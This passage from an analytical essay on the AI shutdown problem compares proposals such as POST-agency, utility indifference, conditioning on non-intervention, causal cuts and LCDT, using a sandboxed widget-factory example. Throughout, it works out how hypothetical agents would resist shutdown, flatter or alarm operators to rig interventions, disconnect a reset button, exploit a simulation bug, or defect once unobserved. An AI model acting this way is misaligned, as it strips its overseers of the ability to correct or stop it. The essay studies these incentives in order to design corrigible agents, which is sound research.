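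- If the goal scores how good each move is in whatever position the program is given, the altered board is just another position. The best move there is a mathematical fact that the programmers can't change, and the program has no reason to mind what they did.
- If the goal scores one abstract game, played by the rules from an empty board, the altered position isn't part of that game. The program has no reason to prevent the change, but its goal no longer tells it what to do next.

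The defender is therefore right that a goal can be independent of the actual run. In the second case, there is no path from the operators' decision to the score, so by the test in the previous section the agent can't have a control incentive on that decision. Such a goal would also be useful. People who want good Go moves or factory plans can ask for the move or plan that scores best in a fixed model, and they don't need an agent that cares how a particular run goes.

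It is less clear whether the program would care about being shut down. Someone may unplug it before it finishes computing its move. If an unfinished computation counts as a bad move, the program has a reason to avoid being unplugged, even though its goal concerns only an abstract position. If the goal evaluates what the program would have answered with unlimited time, unplugging it makes no difference, but then it is hard to say what the physical program achieves by thinking at all. The critic raised a similar point about hardware: a Go program that understood the physical world might want to seize more computers to think better and win more often. It would have this reason to seize computers under the second reading too, if the score depends on the moves it actually finds.

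Another participant doubted that a program trained by trial and error would have any such goal. Training leaves it with habits that worked, and the utility function that best fits those habits probably wouldn't be "win every game of Go you start". AlphaGo, like MuZero, also has no model of its power cord, so the fact that it doesn't resist being unplugged is weak evidence about more capable agents.

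### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different approach. Every scheme so far puts a value on an interrupted run and compares it with the value of a complete one. Thornley proposes training agents that don't make the comparison. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start until shutdown, and its length is how long that takes. The condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

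1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

So an agent could prefer making 80 widgets in 100 days to making 70 in the same time, but have no preference between either of these and making 60 widgets and then being shut down on day 60.

"No preference" is weaker than indifference here. If you are indifferent between two job offers, an extra dollar on one of them makes you prefer it. If the jobs are very different, you might have no preference between them, even with the extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The equalising constant makes an agent indifferent, so any change in its prospects gives it a preference. A preferential gap remains after such changes, so designers don't have to find the exact value of a shutdown.

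This departs from standard expected utility theory, which assumes that an agent can rank any two options. It also raises the worry that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one might choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it.

Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world gives every possible run length some probability, whatever it does, so resisting shutdown only shifts probability from some lengths to others. An agent that has no preference between several outcomes shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't give the server a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent has the property Thornley calls Neutrality if it never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

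In Thornley's main example, an agent makes paperclips, and people want to shut it down early. By resisting, the agent gives up one paperclip but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so the neutral agent allows it.

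This kind of reasoning is known to go wrong when an action affects which case arises. In a well-known example that Thornley discusses, a shady character offers to "protect" your parked car for $10. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you'd rather still have the $10. Yet you should probably pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails here because you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it doesn't make the same mistake.

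The argument applies whenever resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more run lengths and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance uses time, energy or computing power that could have gone into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that blocks shutdown by accident, because the most convenient site for its paperclip factory happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Having several separate buttons would make such an accident unlikely.

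Another exception is an agent that would treat avoiding shutdown after resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips. Neutrality then doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley argues that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist. In Thornley's illustration, this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown by only 0.0001.

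To be useful, such an agent also needs a way to choose when one action is better in a short run and another is better in a long run. Thornley extends Neutrality to a rule under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. Suppose it can earn \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 later if it is still running. The first option earns \$1 in either run, for a total of \$2. The second earns nothing in the short run and \$3 in the long run, for a total of \$3. The agent therefore takes the second option, whether the chance of an early shutdown is 1% or 99%.

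The experiments so far are small. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. The agents collect coins and can step on buttons that make the game last longer. The training reward encourages them to produce each possible game length equally often. The researchers measure the agents' usefulness by comparing the coins they collect with the most available in a game of that length. These games can test whether training produces this pattern of choices, but not whether the pattern would hold in an agent that can model its operators.

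One critic of the proposal argued that real actions will usually be better for some run lengths and worse for others, as in the investment example. The agent's behaviour would then depend almost entirely on how it settles those cases, and the critic expected most ways of settling them to be catastrophic. Thornley answered that the condition only has to rule out resistance to shutdown, and that the agent can settle the other cases by maximising expected utility.

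The critic's second example is harder to dismiss. Suppose a paperclip agent wants a helper. Writing one that shares its unusual attitude to shutdown would take 99,000 keystrokes, while writing an ordinary paperclip maximiser would take only 55,000. The agent writes the ordinary one and puts it on an unsecured server in Singapore. By the time anyone notices, shutting down the original achieves very little. The agent chose the ordinary maximiser because it took fewer keystrokes, and it gave up nothing to resist shutdown.

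Thornley replies that copying itself would be the easiest way for an AI to get a helper, and the copy would be neutral too. Making a different kind of agent would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. In discussion, Thornley added that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, since the purpose of hiding would be to avoid shutdown. The critic doubted that subtlety always has this purpose. Someone trying to take over a company isn't thinking about being killed, but will probably still be patient, subtle and manipulative, because that is how to succeed. The critic seems right, since neutrality removes one reason for deceiving people, but deception may also lead to more paperclips within a run of any given length.

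### What happens with resets and edits

In the factory example, the run ends on day 100 whether or not the operators reset it to an earlier state. Because the length is the same either way, a neutral agent is free to prefer 80 widgets to 30, and one that is any good at making widgets will. Flattering reports again raise its expected score from 60 to 70. A neutral agent must write them, because when only one length is possible, it must choose whatever it prefers within that length. The edit that adds a machine doesn't change the length either, so the agent will give up 2 widgets to encourage it.

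Thornley's proposal helps if a reset also restarts the 100-day clock, since the run then lasts longer. But whether the clock restarts depends on how the operators happen to run the sandbox. Thornley designed the proposal for shutdown, and a sandboxed agent faces two other kinds of intervention.

Designers could try to extend the idea by training the agent to have preferences only between runs with the same interventions. It would then compare plain and flattering reports separately for runs with and without a reset. Plain reports yield five more widgets in either case (80 against 75 without a reset, 30 against 25 with one), so the agent wouldn't give up widgets to flatter its operators. If it also ignored the probability of a reset, as Thornley's agents ignore the probability of each length, it would gain nothing from forecasting resets either.

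It would plan badly, though. In the previous section, the steady plan yielded 80 widgets if left alone and 30 after a reset, while the front-loaded plan yielded 65 and 50. An agent that gives both cases equal weight compares totals of 110 for the steady plan and 115 for the front-loaded one, and chooses front-loading. It would do this even if the chance of a reset were only 1%, when front-loading yields almost 15 fewer widgets on average. Designers could give the reset case less weight, but they would have to estimate how often resets happen and keep the estimate up to date.

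"The same interventions" would also need a definition. Trajectory length is a single number that a clock can measure, but interventions can differ in endless ways. Cutting the water supply by 50%, for example, is slightly different from cutting it by 49%. If these count as different interventions, the agent has no preference between the resulting runs, however much better one of them is. If they count as the same, the agent can prefer the milder cut and has a reason to persuade the operators to choose it.

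## What if the goal counts only runs in which nobody intervened?

It would be simpler to tell the agent to ignore interrupted runs, but that could mean scoring them as zero, leaving them out of the average, or compensating the agent for them. The factory agent behaves quite differently under each of these rules.

Counting a run with an intervention as zero widgets is the worst choice. The agent then expects $0.6 \times 80 = 48$ widgets with plain reports and $0.9 \times 75 = 67.5$ with flattering ones. Flattery therefore gains it 19.5 widgets, compared with 10 when a reset left 30 in the factory. The agent would give up as many as 26 widgets to flatter its operators, up from just under 15.

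### Averaging over uninterrupted runs

Leaving interrupted runs out of the average works much better. The agent then conditions on non-intervention, which means that it judges an action $a$ by its expected score given $N$, the event that nobody intervenes:

$$E[U \mid N, a] = \frac{\sum_{s \in N} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)}{P(N \mid a)}$$

The zero-scoring agent maximises the numerator of the fraction. An agent that counts only uninterrupted runs also divides by the chance of such a run, which cancels the benefit of raising that chance. For this agent, plain reports are worth $48 / 0.6 = 80$ and flattering ones $67.5 / 0.9 = 75$, so it writes plain reports.

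This restriction succeeds in making the agent unwilling to give up even one widget for influence that only changes how often the operators intervene. The agent also has no use for a forecast of resets. An uninterrupted run yields 80 widgets under the steady plan and 65 under the front-loaded one, so the agent picks the steady plan even if it knows that a reset is coming.

That indifference can lead the agent to choose a plan that makes fewer widgets on average. If the chance of a reset is 90%, the steady plan averages 35 widgets and the front-loaded plan 51.5, but the agent still picks the steady one. The operators also lose their power to deter it. Suppose a bug in the simulation would let the agent finish with 200 widgets, and the operators would notice and reset the factory 95% of the time. An ordinary maximiser expects $0.05 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 30 = 38.5$ widgets from using the bug,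 so it leaves the bug alone. An agent that looks only at uninterrupted runs compares 200 widgets with the 80 it would make otherwise, so it uses the bug.

Scoring runs with an intervention as zero is easy to confuse with leaving them out, because the two lead to the same choices in one important case. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does affects its probability. They prove that an agent whose reward is a fixed constant whenever an unriggable event happens will behave exactly like an agent that thinks the event is impossible. For example, an agent that is sure a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent that gets the same reward whenever the coin lands heads would do the same, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward.

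If the factory's operators chose which runs to reset by rolling dice, scoring those runs as zero would do no harm. The agent would compare 48 with 39 instead of 80 with 65, and would choose the steady plan either way. The two rules lead to different choices only when the agent can influence the operators.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea to a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. The robot earns the most by giving everybody a wristband. A human checks the IDs of a random 1% of guests and corrects any mistakes. If the robot's reward counts only the guests who are checked, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. This works because the robot can't affect which guests the human checks. But sandbox operators usually decide whether to intervene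 by looking at what the agent has done.

### Arranging for interruptions

An agent can raise an average by improving the runs or by excluding the bad ones. Suppose luck makes an uninterrupted run in the factory worth either 100 widgets or 60, with equal chance, so that the average is still 80. By giving up 5 widgets of output, the agent can arrange its reports so that they alarm the operators in exactly the unlucky runs. Only the lucky runs then go uninterrupted, and the agent's conditional score is $100 - 5 = 95$.

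So the agent now manipulates its operators into intervening. The factory gains nothing from this. If a reset leaves 30 widgets as before, minus the 5 that the agent gave up, the true average is 60 with or without the rigged reports. The agent would still rig them if it had to give up 19 widgets to do so, which would cut the true average to 46.

This is the outcome-pump effect, in which good outcomes look likely because the agent has arranged for the bad ones to fall in cases that the goal ignores. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that gives a fixed weight of 25% to the case in which someone presses a switch, whatever the real chance is. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the switch and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. All the strikes now fall in the case with 25% of the weight,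 so the AI acts as though it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. In the same way, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the switch if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

An agent that counts only runs without intervention gives interrupted runs no weight. If operators intervene whenever a gamble fails, the agent treats the gamble as certain to succeed, so it would take terrible gambles. Suppose a reckless production method has a one in a thousand chance of making 1,000 widgets and otherwise wrecks the factory. If the agent can get the operators to step in after every wreck, it rates this method at 1,000 widgets and careful work at 80.

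### Paying for the interruption

Compensation keeps interrupted runs in the average but changes their value. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) made what Arbital describes as the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem. He imagines someone with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wants to avoid this has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. An AI indifferent to the explosion would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail, and the person could then still stop it.

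Armstrong wanted this indifference without having to understand the AI's utility function $u$. He takes a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that has two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. Among possible worlds that are identical up to the event, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of those with outcome 1 and $U(E_0)$ the average of those with outcome 0. In the worlds with outcome 1, the AI's new utility is

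$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

In the other worlds it stays at $u$. Both outcomes now have the same average, so the AI has no reason to care how likely each one is. The operators can then connect the event to the explosives so that the event very probably sets them off. Unlike the fixed compensation $h$ in the previous section, this compensation adjusts to the AI's circumstances, so it goes up if the AI wins the lottery before the event.

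Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant. If the AI learned that outcome 0 was impossible, calculating the compensation would also require dividing zero by zero. He admitted that people probably couldn't sort possible worlds into the required groups themselves, and that leaving the job to the AI would be dangerous.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, compensation depends on the actual press of a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and another, $U_S$, for shutting down. If its first action is $a_1$, its overall utility is $U_N$ without a press and $U_S + f(a_1)$ with one, where

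$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The first term adds what the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects from $U_S$. Suppose a clean shutdown of the factory has a $U_S$ of 10. After plain reports, the compensation is $80 - 10 = 70$, and being shut down is worth 80 in total. After flattering reports, the compensation is 65 and the total is 75. Flattery therefore leaves the agent 5 widgets worse off whether or not anybody presses the button.

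The agent does shut down once the button is pressed. By then $f(a_1)$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. This improves on leaving interrupted runs out of the goal, which doesn't specify what the agent should do after an intervention. But agents with either goal behave identically before the press. The compensated agent expects $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses $a_1$ to maximise that quantity. Soares and colleagues prove that it acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser that believes nobody will press the button, so it also has the outcome-pump effect.

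They demonstrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss has an expected score of 5. If it first builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues call this an incentive to "manage the news". The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. The arm changes only what the agent can infer from an unpressed button. It has no effect on the coin, just as pushing up a barometer needle has no effect on the weather.

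The agent can also have the reverse incentive. If something already presses the button on heads, the agent gains by removing it, and the operators could be what presses it. Soares and colleagues treat $U_N$ as an untrusted first attempt at a goal. A very high score might mean that the agent has found a loophole, like the bug in the factory, so careful operators would want to stop such a run. If they tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. Suppose the factory's operators interrupt every 100-widget run because the total looks suspicious. Uninterrupted runs then average only 60 widgets. The agent could bring the conditional average back to 80 by hiding its good luck, and it would give up nearly 20 widgets to do so.

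It may be impossible for an agent to be indifferent to an event such as shutdown without making some bad bets. According to *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions at once. The first is about betting sensibly, and restricts how the agent may choose between actions that make the event equally likely. The second is a weak form of indifference to the event, which seems necessary for robust indifference but not sufficient.

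### The minus sign in the compensation

Arbital discusses a similar formula in which a button press adds an offset, $\theta$, to the agent's score. The offset equals the best expected score from normal work minus the best expected score from shutting down. (Arbital attributes the formula to Armstrong's report, but the report compares the outcomes of a random event.) Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argue that the offset fails no matter how the agent recalculates it.

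Suppose the factory agent starts with $\theta = 80 - 10 = 70$ and might discover on day 30 that it can make 120 widgets. If it then recalculates, $\theta$ becomes 110 and the agent is indifferent to shutdown again. But on day 1 it judges that case by the original offset of 70, which makes an interrupted run worth 80 and an uninterrupted one worth 120. It would want its later self to resist shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent the recalculation. This conflict between what an agent wants now and how it will later choose is called dynamic inconsistency.

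The designers could avoid the disagreement by building the recalculation into the utility function from the start. But this causes a different problem, because the offset subtracts the shutdown score. Suppose an action would turn a clean shutdown worth 10 into a disaster worth −1,000. The offset rises from 70 to 1,080, so the total is still 80 and the agent doesn't care about the disaster. It will ignore any damage it does to the shutdown case, including damage to its own ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues found the same flaw in $f(a_1)$. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this flaw but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

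The compensation also has to match the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version that pays an AI whatever it would expect to receive from the moment it reaches a state where people can press the button. The AI might do slightly better by never reaching that state, for example by using the button's parts for something else, and would then have a reason to get rid of the button. The paper suggests instead paying the AI what it would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown.

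### Attempts at repair

One repair tries to adjust the agent's goal while keeping its beliefs accurate. *The best value indifference method so far*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that will serve either of two goals, $R_0$ or $R_1$, with equal probability, depending on what people tell it. The agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges to get $R_0$ only if the ticket wins. If the agent's action shifts the chances of the two goals, the method reweights them so that each still gets half the weight on average. The agent then serves $R_0$ if the ticket wins and an almost equal mixture of $R_0$ and $R_1$ if it loses. It gains nothing by tying its goal to the lottery, and it still believes the ticket will almost certainly lose.

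This method weakens the operators' control over the agent. Suppose $R_1$ is the goal of shutting down. If the agent has tied its shutdown to the ticket and the ticket loses, the operators are left with an agent that still gives about half its weight to its old goal. The post acknowledges that the agent may not follow the exact goal that people want. A commenter tried to write down a simple shutdown problem in this framework but couldn't get it to work, because the method needs probabilities that the post hadn't specified.

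*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the condition depend on the agent's own choice. In its example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent from refusing a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it crosses the tile repeatedly to trigger more of them.

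Hudson first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to take a detour. The agent's reward for an action is then the score it predicts under its original goal if it refuses, even if it accepts. Accepting also earns it a small bonus. Its best choice is to walk straight to the target and accept a shutdown on the way. The agent must be myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current action. That reward already includes the action's predicted long-term effects, and the agent receives it before carrying out the action.

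This seems to stop the outcome pump. An agent that builds the arm and then refuses to shut down has only a 50% chance of heads, so it still expects 5. Its refusal is its own choice, so unlike an unpressed button, it isn't evidence about how the coin landed. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds. With language models, prompt instructions alone greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor.

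The method covers only requests sent through designated channels, and Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking requests when the agent loses nothing by doing so. The agent also has a real veto, and only the bonus gives it a reason not to block requests. To protect a sandbox in the same way, designers would have to give the agent a veto over resets and edits too.

### Why there may be no stable action

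The AI in the asteroid example goes wrong partly because it assumes a 25% chance of a press when the real chance is 99%. The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that would make the assumed chance correct. In the simple version that Arbital discusses first, the agent looks for an action $a_0$ that maximises

$$(1 - q)\, E[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] + q\, E[U_S \mid a, \text{press}]$$

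over all actions $a$, where $q$ is the real chance of a press if the agent takes $a_0$. Such an action is "stable": it is the best choice given the probability that it produces.

There may be no policy that remains best given the chance of a press it produces. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking, both of the AI's utility functions count a strike as a disaster, and the chance of a press is initially set at 10%. With that chance fixed, the AI does best to press the button exactly when the asteroid strikes, which seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%. But the real chance of a press is then 99%. With the chance fixed at 99%, the AI does best to press exactly when the asteroid misses, which seems to cut the chance of a strike to 1%. The real chance of a press is now 1%, so pressing when the asteroid strikes looks best again.

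A better search wouldn't help. Whenever $q$ equals the real chance of a press, the calculation correctly gives the asteroid a 1% chance of missing, whatever the AI does with the button. But for every value of $q$, one of the two tricks appears to give at least a 50% chance of a miss. So no action can be the best choice at the value of $q$ it produces, even if the AI can choose at random. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal used $do(\ldots)$ instead of ordinary conditioning, to cut the link between the button and the asteroid.

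### Which runs go uninterrupted?

A run can go uninterrupted without having satisfied the operators. They may have been away, the agent may have deceived them, or they may have tried to intervene and failed. A goal that counts only runs in which nobody intervened treats these cases alike.

Suppose the operators are away for 10% of runs, and otherwise interrupt half of the runs in which the agent works normally. Then 55% of runs go uninterrupted, and the operators are away in 18% of those. Now suppose the agent tries something so alarming that operators who are present will stop it 98% of the time. Only 11.8% of runs go uninterrupted, and the operators are away in 85% of those. The more alarming the plan, the more the agent will plan as though nobody is watching. (This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.)

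The agent might even prefer to alarm its operators. Suppose that operators, when present, take 20 widgets from each run for inspection. An uninterrupted run is then worth about 64 widgets if the agent works normally and about 77 if it follows the alarming plan, because the runs that remain uninterrupted under that plan are mostly those with no operators present to take widgets. The agent would therefore give up as many as about 13 widgets to alarm them.

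Armstrong's random event selects runs in which people pressed the button and nothing changed. *all the indifference designs*, a post that collects these proposals, points out that the comparison should be with a world in which people chose not to press it. If the button fails, people are likely to try something else. They could be told not to use bombs in that case, but *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* dismisses this as brittle and unrealistic. An agent that plans for these rare worlds may therefore expect resistance, which gives it a new reason to manipulate people. Hudson makes a similar complaint about Thornley's agents, which treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

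*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which compensation does make an agent follow shutdown instructions and benefit its user. The main condition is that any plan that is best when nobody orders a shutdown must also keep the human vigilant and able to order one. Another is that caution has no downside. Designers therefore need to know in advance that the operators are paying attention in the agent's favourite uninterrupted runs. In the inspection example, the operators are away in most of those runs.

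## What if the agent plans as though nobody could intervene?

The outcome-pump effect arises because an agent that counts only uninterrupted runs treats the lack of an intervention as evidence. If its reports alarm the operators into intervening in every unlucky run, then a run without an intervention must have been lucky. Designers could instead have the agent *set* the operators' decision to "none" in its calculations. A decision set this way is no evidence of luck, just as a barometer needle pushed down by hand is no evidence of a storm. The agent then judges each action by a causal counterfactual, written $do(\text{none})$.

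In the factory, where luck makes an uninterrupted run worth either 100 widgets or 60 with equal chance, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw the diagram. The agent's action and luck both affect the factory directly. They also affect the reports, which affect the operators' decision, which affects the factory.
2. Erase every arrow into the operators' decision and write in "none".
3. For each action, follow the remaining arrows to the score, and average over luck using its ordinary probabilities.
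4. Take the action with the highest average.

Honest work scores $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80$. Flattering reports reduce output by 5 widgets and now achieve nothing, so they score 75. The selective alarm also reduces output by 5 widgets and scores $0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 55 = 75$. The agent therefore writes plain reports.

The difference from conditioning lies entirely in how much weight the agent gives to good and bad luck. If $\ell$ stands for luck, then

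$$E[U \mid do(\text{none}), a] = \sum_\ell P(\ell)\, E[U \mid \ell, \text{none}, a].$$

An agent that plans as though nobody could intervene uses $P(\ell)$ instead of $P(\ell \mid \text{none}, a)$, which it would use if it conditioned on non-intervention. Its action can change the conditional probability but not $P(\ell)$, so rigging the reports no longer makes good luck look more likely.

The same change removes the agent's reason to use the other tricks from the previous section. The agent has no reason to hide its good luck from suspicious operators, because it expects 80 widgets without hiding anything. It gains nothing by alarming operators who take widgets for inspection, because the chance that those operators are present stays the same whatever it does. The reckless production method has a one in a thousand chance of making 1,000 widgets, so the agent values it at one widget. The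 agent also has no use for forecasts of resets.

Like the conditioning agent, this agent still plans badly when resets are common. If the true chance of a reset is 90%, it picks the steady plan and averages 35 widgets instead of 51.5. It will also exploit a bug in the simulation no matter how likely the operators are to notice. It won't even influence the operators honestly, by fixing the jams properly. The repair sacrifices as many widgets as flattery does, so the agent rates it at 75 too and leaves the jams alone. Repairs and flattery both help the agent through the operators' decision, so erasing the arrows into that decision removes the reason for both.

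Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's proposal for stable actions used $do(\ldots)$ a little differently. As Arbital describes it, their rule still weighs the case where someone presses the button against the case where nobody does, but sets the button from outside in each. In the asteroid example, the AI then puts the chance of a strike at 99% in both cases, no matter what it has arranged for the button to do. Neither trick seems to help any more, so the AI has no reason to keep switching between them.

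Arbital also warns that such an agent might misbehave. The agent can't account for the real correlation between the button and everything else, so it might give the actual world a probability of zero, or close to it. Suppose the factory has a red light that comes on only during a reset. An agent that holds the operators' decision at "none" is certain that the light will stay off. If the light comes on, the agent can't update its beliefs by the usual rules of probability, because that would require dividing by zero. Designers could avoid this case by fixing only decisions that the operators haven't made yet, but weaker signs of a coming reset would still cause a milder version of the problem.

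### Cutting the arrow from the agent to its operators

Designers could instead leave the agent with a realistic estimate of the chance of a reset and remove only its belief that it can change that chance. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, proposes a general rule of this kind. It modifies causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by its effects. The L stands for "lonely". An LCDT agent finds every path in its causal diagram from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last arrow of each path.

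The operators' decision does depend on the agent's action, so the agent needs something to replace the missing arrow. LCDT uses a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for the agent's own action that it doesn't revise while choosing. If the factory agent's prior gives plain reports a probability of 100%, its estimate of the chance of a reset stays at 40% whatever it goes on to write. A prior split evenly between plain and flattering reports would fix that estimate at 25%. Shimi and Hubinger say it isn't clear how to compute the prior, but they show that the choice of prior makes no difference in their test problems. It could matter in the factory, because the estimated chance of a reset determines which production plan looks better.

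With the chance fixed at 40%, plain reports score 60 and flattering ones score $0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 25 = 55$. A perfect forecast is still worth 8 widgets, because the agent can adapt its production plan to it. This agent therefore has reason to predict its operators but not to influence them. It also avoids the mistake above, since it will choose the front-loaded plan if it knows that 90% of runs end in a reset.

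The table compares the two cuts with an ordinary maximiser and with an agent that conditions on non-intervention. It also adds an option in which the agent gives up 5 widgets to disconnect the reset button, so that an order to reset has no effect. An agent has a reason to choose an option that scores higher than plain reports in the same column.

| Option | Ordinary maximiser | Conditioning on non-intervention | Decision set to "none" | Arrow to operators cut |
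|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reports | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Flattering reports | 70 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Alarm in unlucky runs | 60 | 95 | 75 | 55 |
| Disconnecting the button | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Value of a perfect forecast | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If designers cut only the arrow to the operators, the agent still gains 15 widgets by disconnecting the button. It believes that there is a 40% chance of a reset order and that it can't change that chance, but it can change what the order does. A commenter on the LCDT post made the same point about an agent that secretly swaps the wiring of two buttons before a person chooses between them, which changes what the choice does without influencing the person's decision.

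The reply was that such an agent would have no reason to hide what it had done, since it doesn't believe that being seen could affect anyone. People would therefore catch the rewiring during training. The commenter agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the rewiring, but noted that it wouldn't try to reveal it either. If people train away the rewiring they notice, whatever they miss will remain. That seems a serious problem for a sandbox, where the operators' power consists of a few mechanisms that the agent may be able to reach.

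One way to close this gap is to combine the cut with a fixed score for interrupted runs. The cut makes the operators' decision unriggable only in the agent's planning model, but that is enough for Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem to apply, so the agent will act as if a reset were impossible. If every run with a reset order scores zero, plain reports are worth $0.6 \times 80 = 48$, and both flattery and disconnecting the button are worth 45. But the agent no longer values forecasts and goes back to choosing the steady plan whatever the chance of a reset.

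Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, belong to the same family. Such an objective counts only an action's effects along certain causal paths.

### An agent that can't ask anyone to open a door

Shimi and Hubinger accepted a large loss of usefulness to rule out deception. In one of their test problems, an agent passes through a series of decision points without knowing which one it has reached. An overseer watches only the points that represent training, and the rest represent deployment. At each point the agent can cooperate, which usually just moves it to the next point, or defect. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the agent's run, but defecting in deployment earns 4.

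An agent that thinks ahead has a reason to behave well until nobody is watching. An LCDT agent, however, plans as though its choice cannot affect the overseer, so it assumes that the choice makes no difference in training. It decides based on deployment alone, where it does better by defecting, and so it defects in both training and deployment. Shimi and Hubinger consider this the right result, because people can see the bad behaviour in training and correct it.

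They admit that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", since it doesn't believe that the request would change what the human does. Such an agent running a factory would never ask its operators for more raw materials. LCDT also cuts the links to the agent's own later decisions, which makes it harder for the agent to plan over 100 days. It can still start something on day 1 if, under its prior, its later self is likely to continue, but it can't count on persuading or preparing that later self. Sandbox designers could keep those links and cut only the ones to the operators, as in the factory calculation above.

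Designers would still have to tell the agent which parts of its world model are agents. According to Shimi and Hubinger, all of LCDT's guarantees disappear if this labelling fails. If the agent models a human as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT won't stop it from manipulating that person. One commenter imagined an agent reasoning that it obviously can't influence people, but that it has found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that make useful things happen.

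Another commenter questioned whether the edited model makes sense. If an LCDT agent considers burning a kite that somebody is flying, it has to assume that doing so won't change what the person does. It may then be almost certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% confident that the person is still flying it. A second reader suggested that the agent would picture the person miming, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. Similarly, the factory agent could delete the saved state that a reset restores, but it would still have to assume a 40% chance that the operators will restore it.

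The commenter worried that such an agent would do enormous damage through its effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger accepted the incoherence but replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily one with good goals. He added that an agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training.

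Hubinger prefers to use LCDT for an agent that imitates a trustworthy system, such as an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of many simulated copies of themselves. An imitator doesn't need to influence anyone, so it loses little from the cuts. The critic then asked how the agent could accurately simulate people without creating something it would have to label an agent. Hubinger conceded this was a real concern. An agent that runs a factory for its operators is further from the intended use, so most of the drawbacks apply to it in full.

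### Planning in one world and acting in another

Under both cuts, the agent plans with a model that it could discover to be false. Earlier, critics of Armstrong's room objected that a capable AI would correct an inaccurate model. LCDT avoids this by applying its cuts only when the agent makes a decision, so the agent can keep learning from a model in which its actions do affect people.

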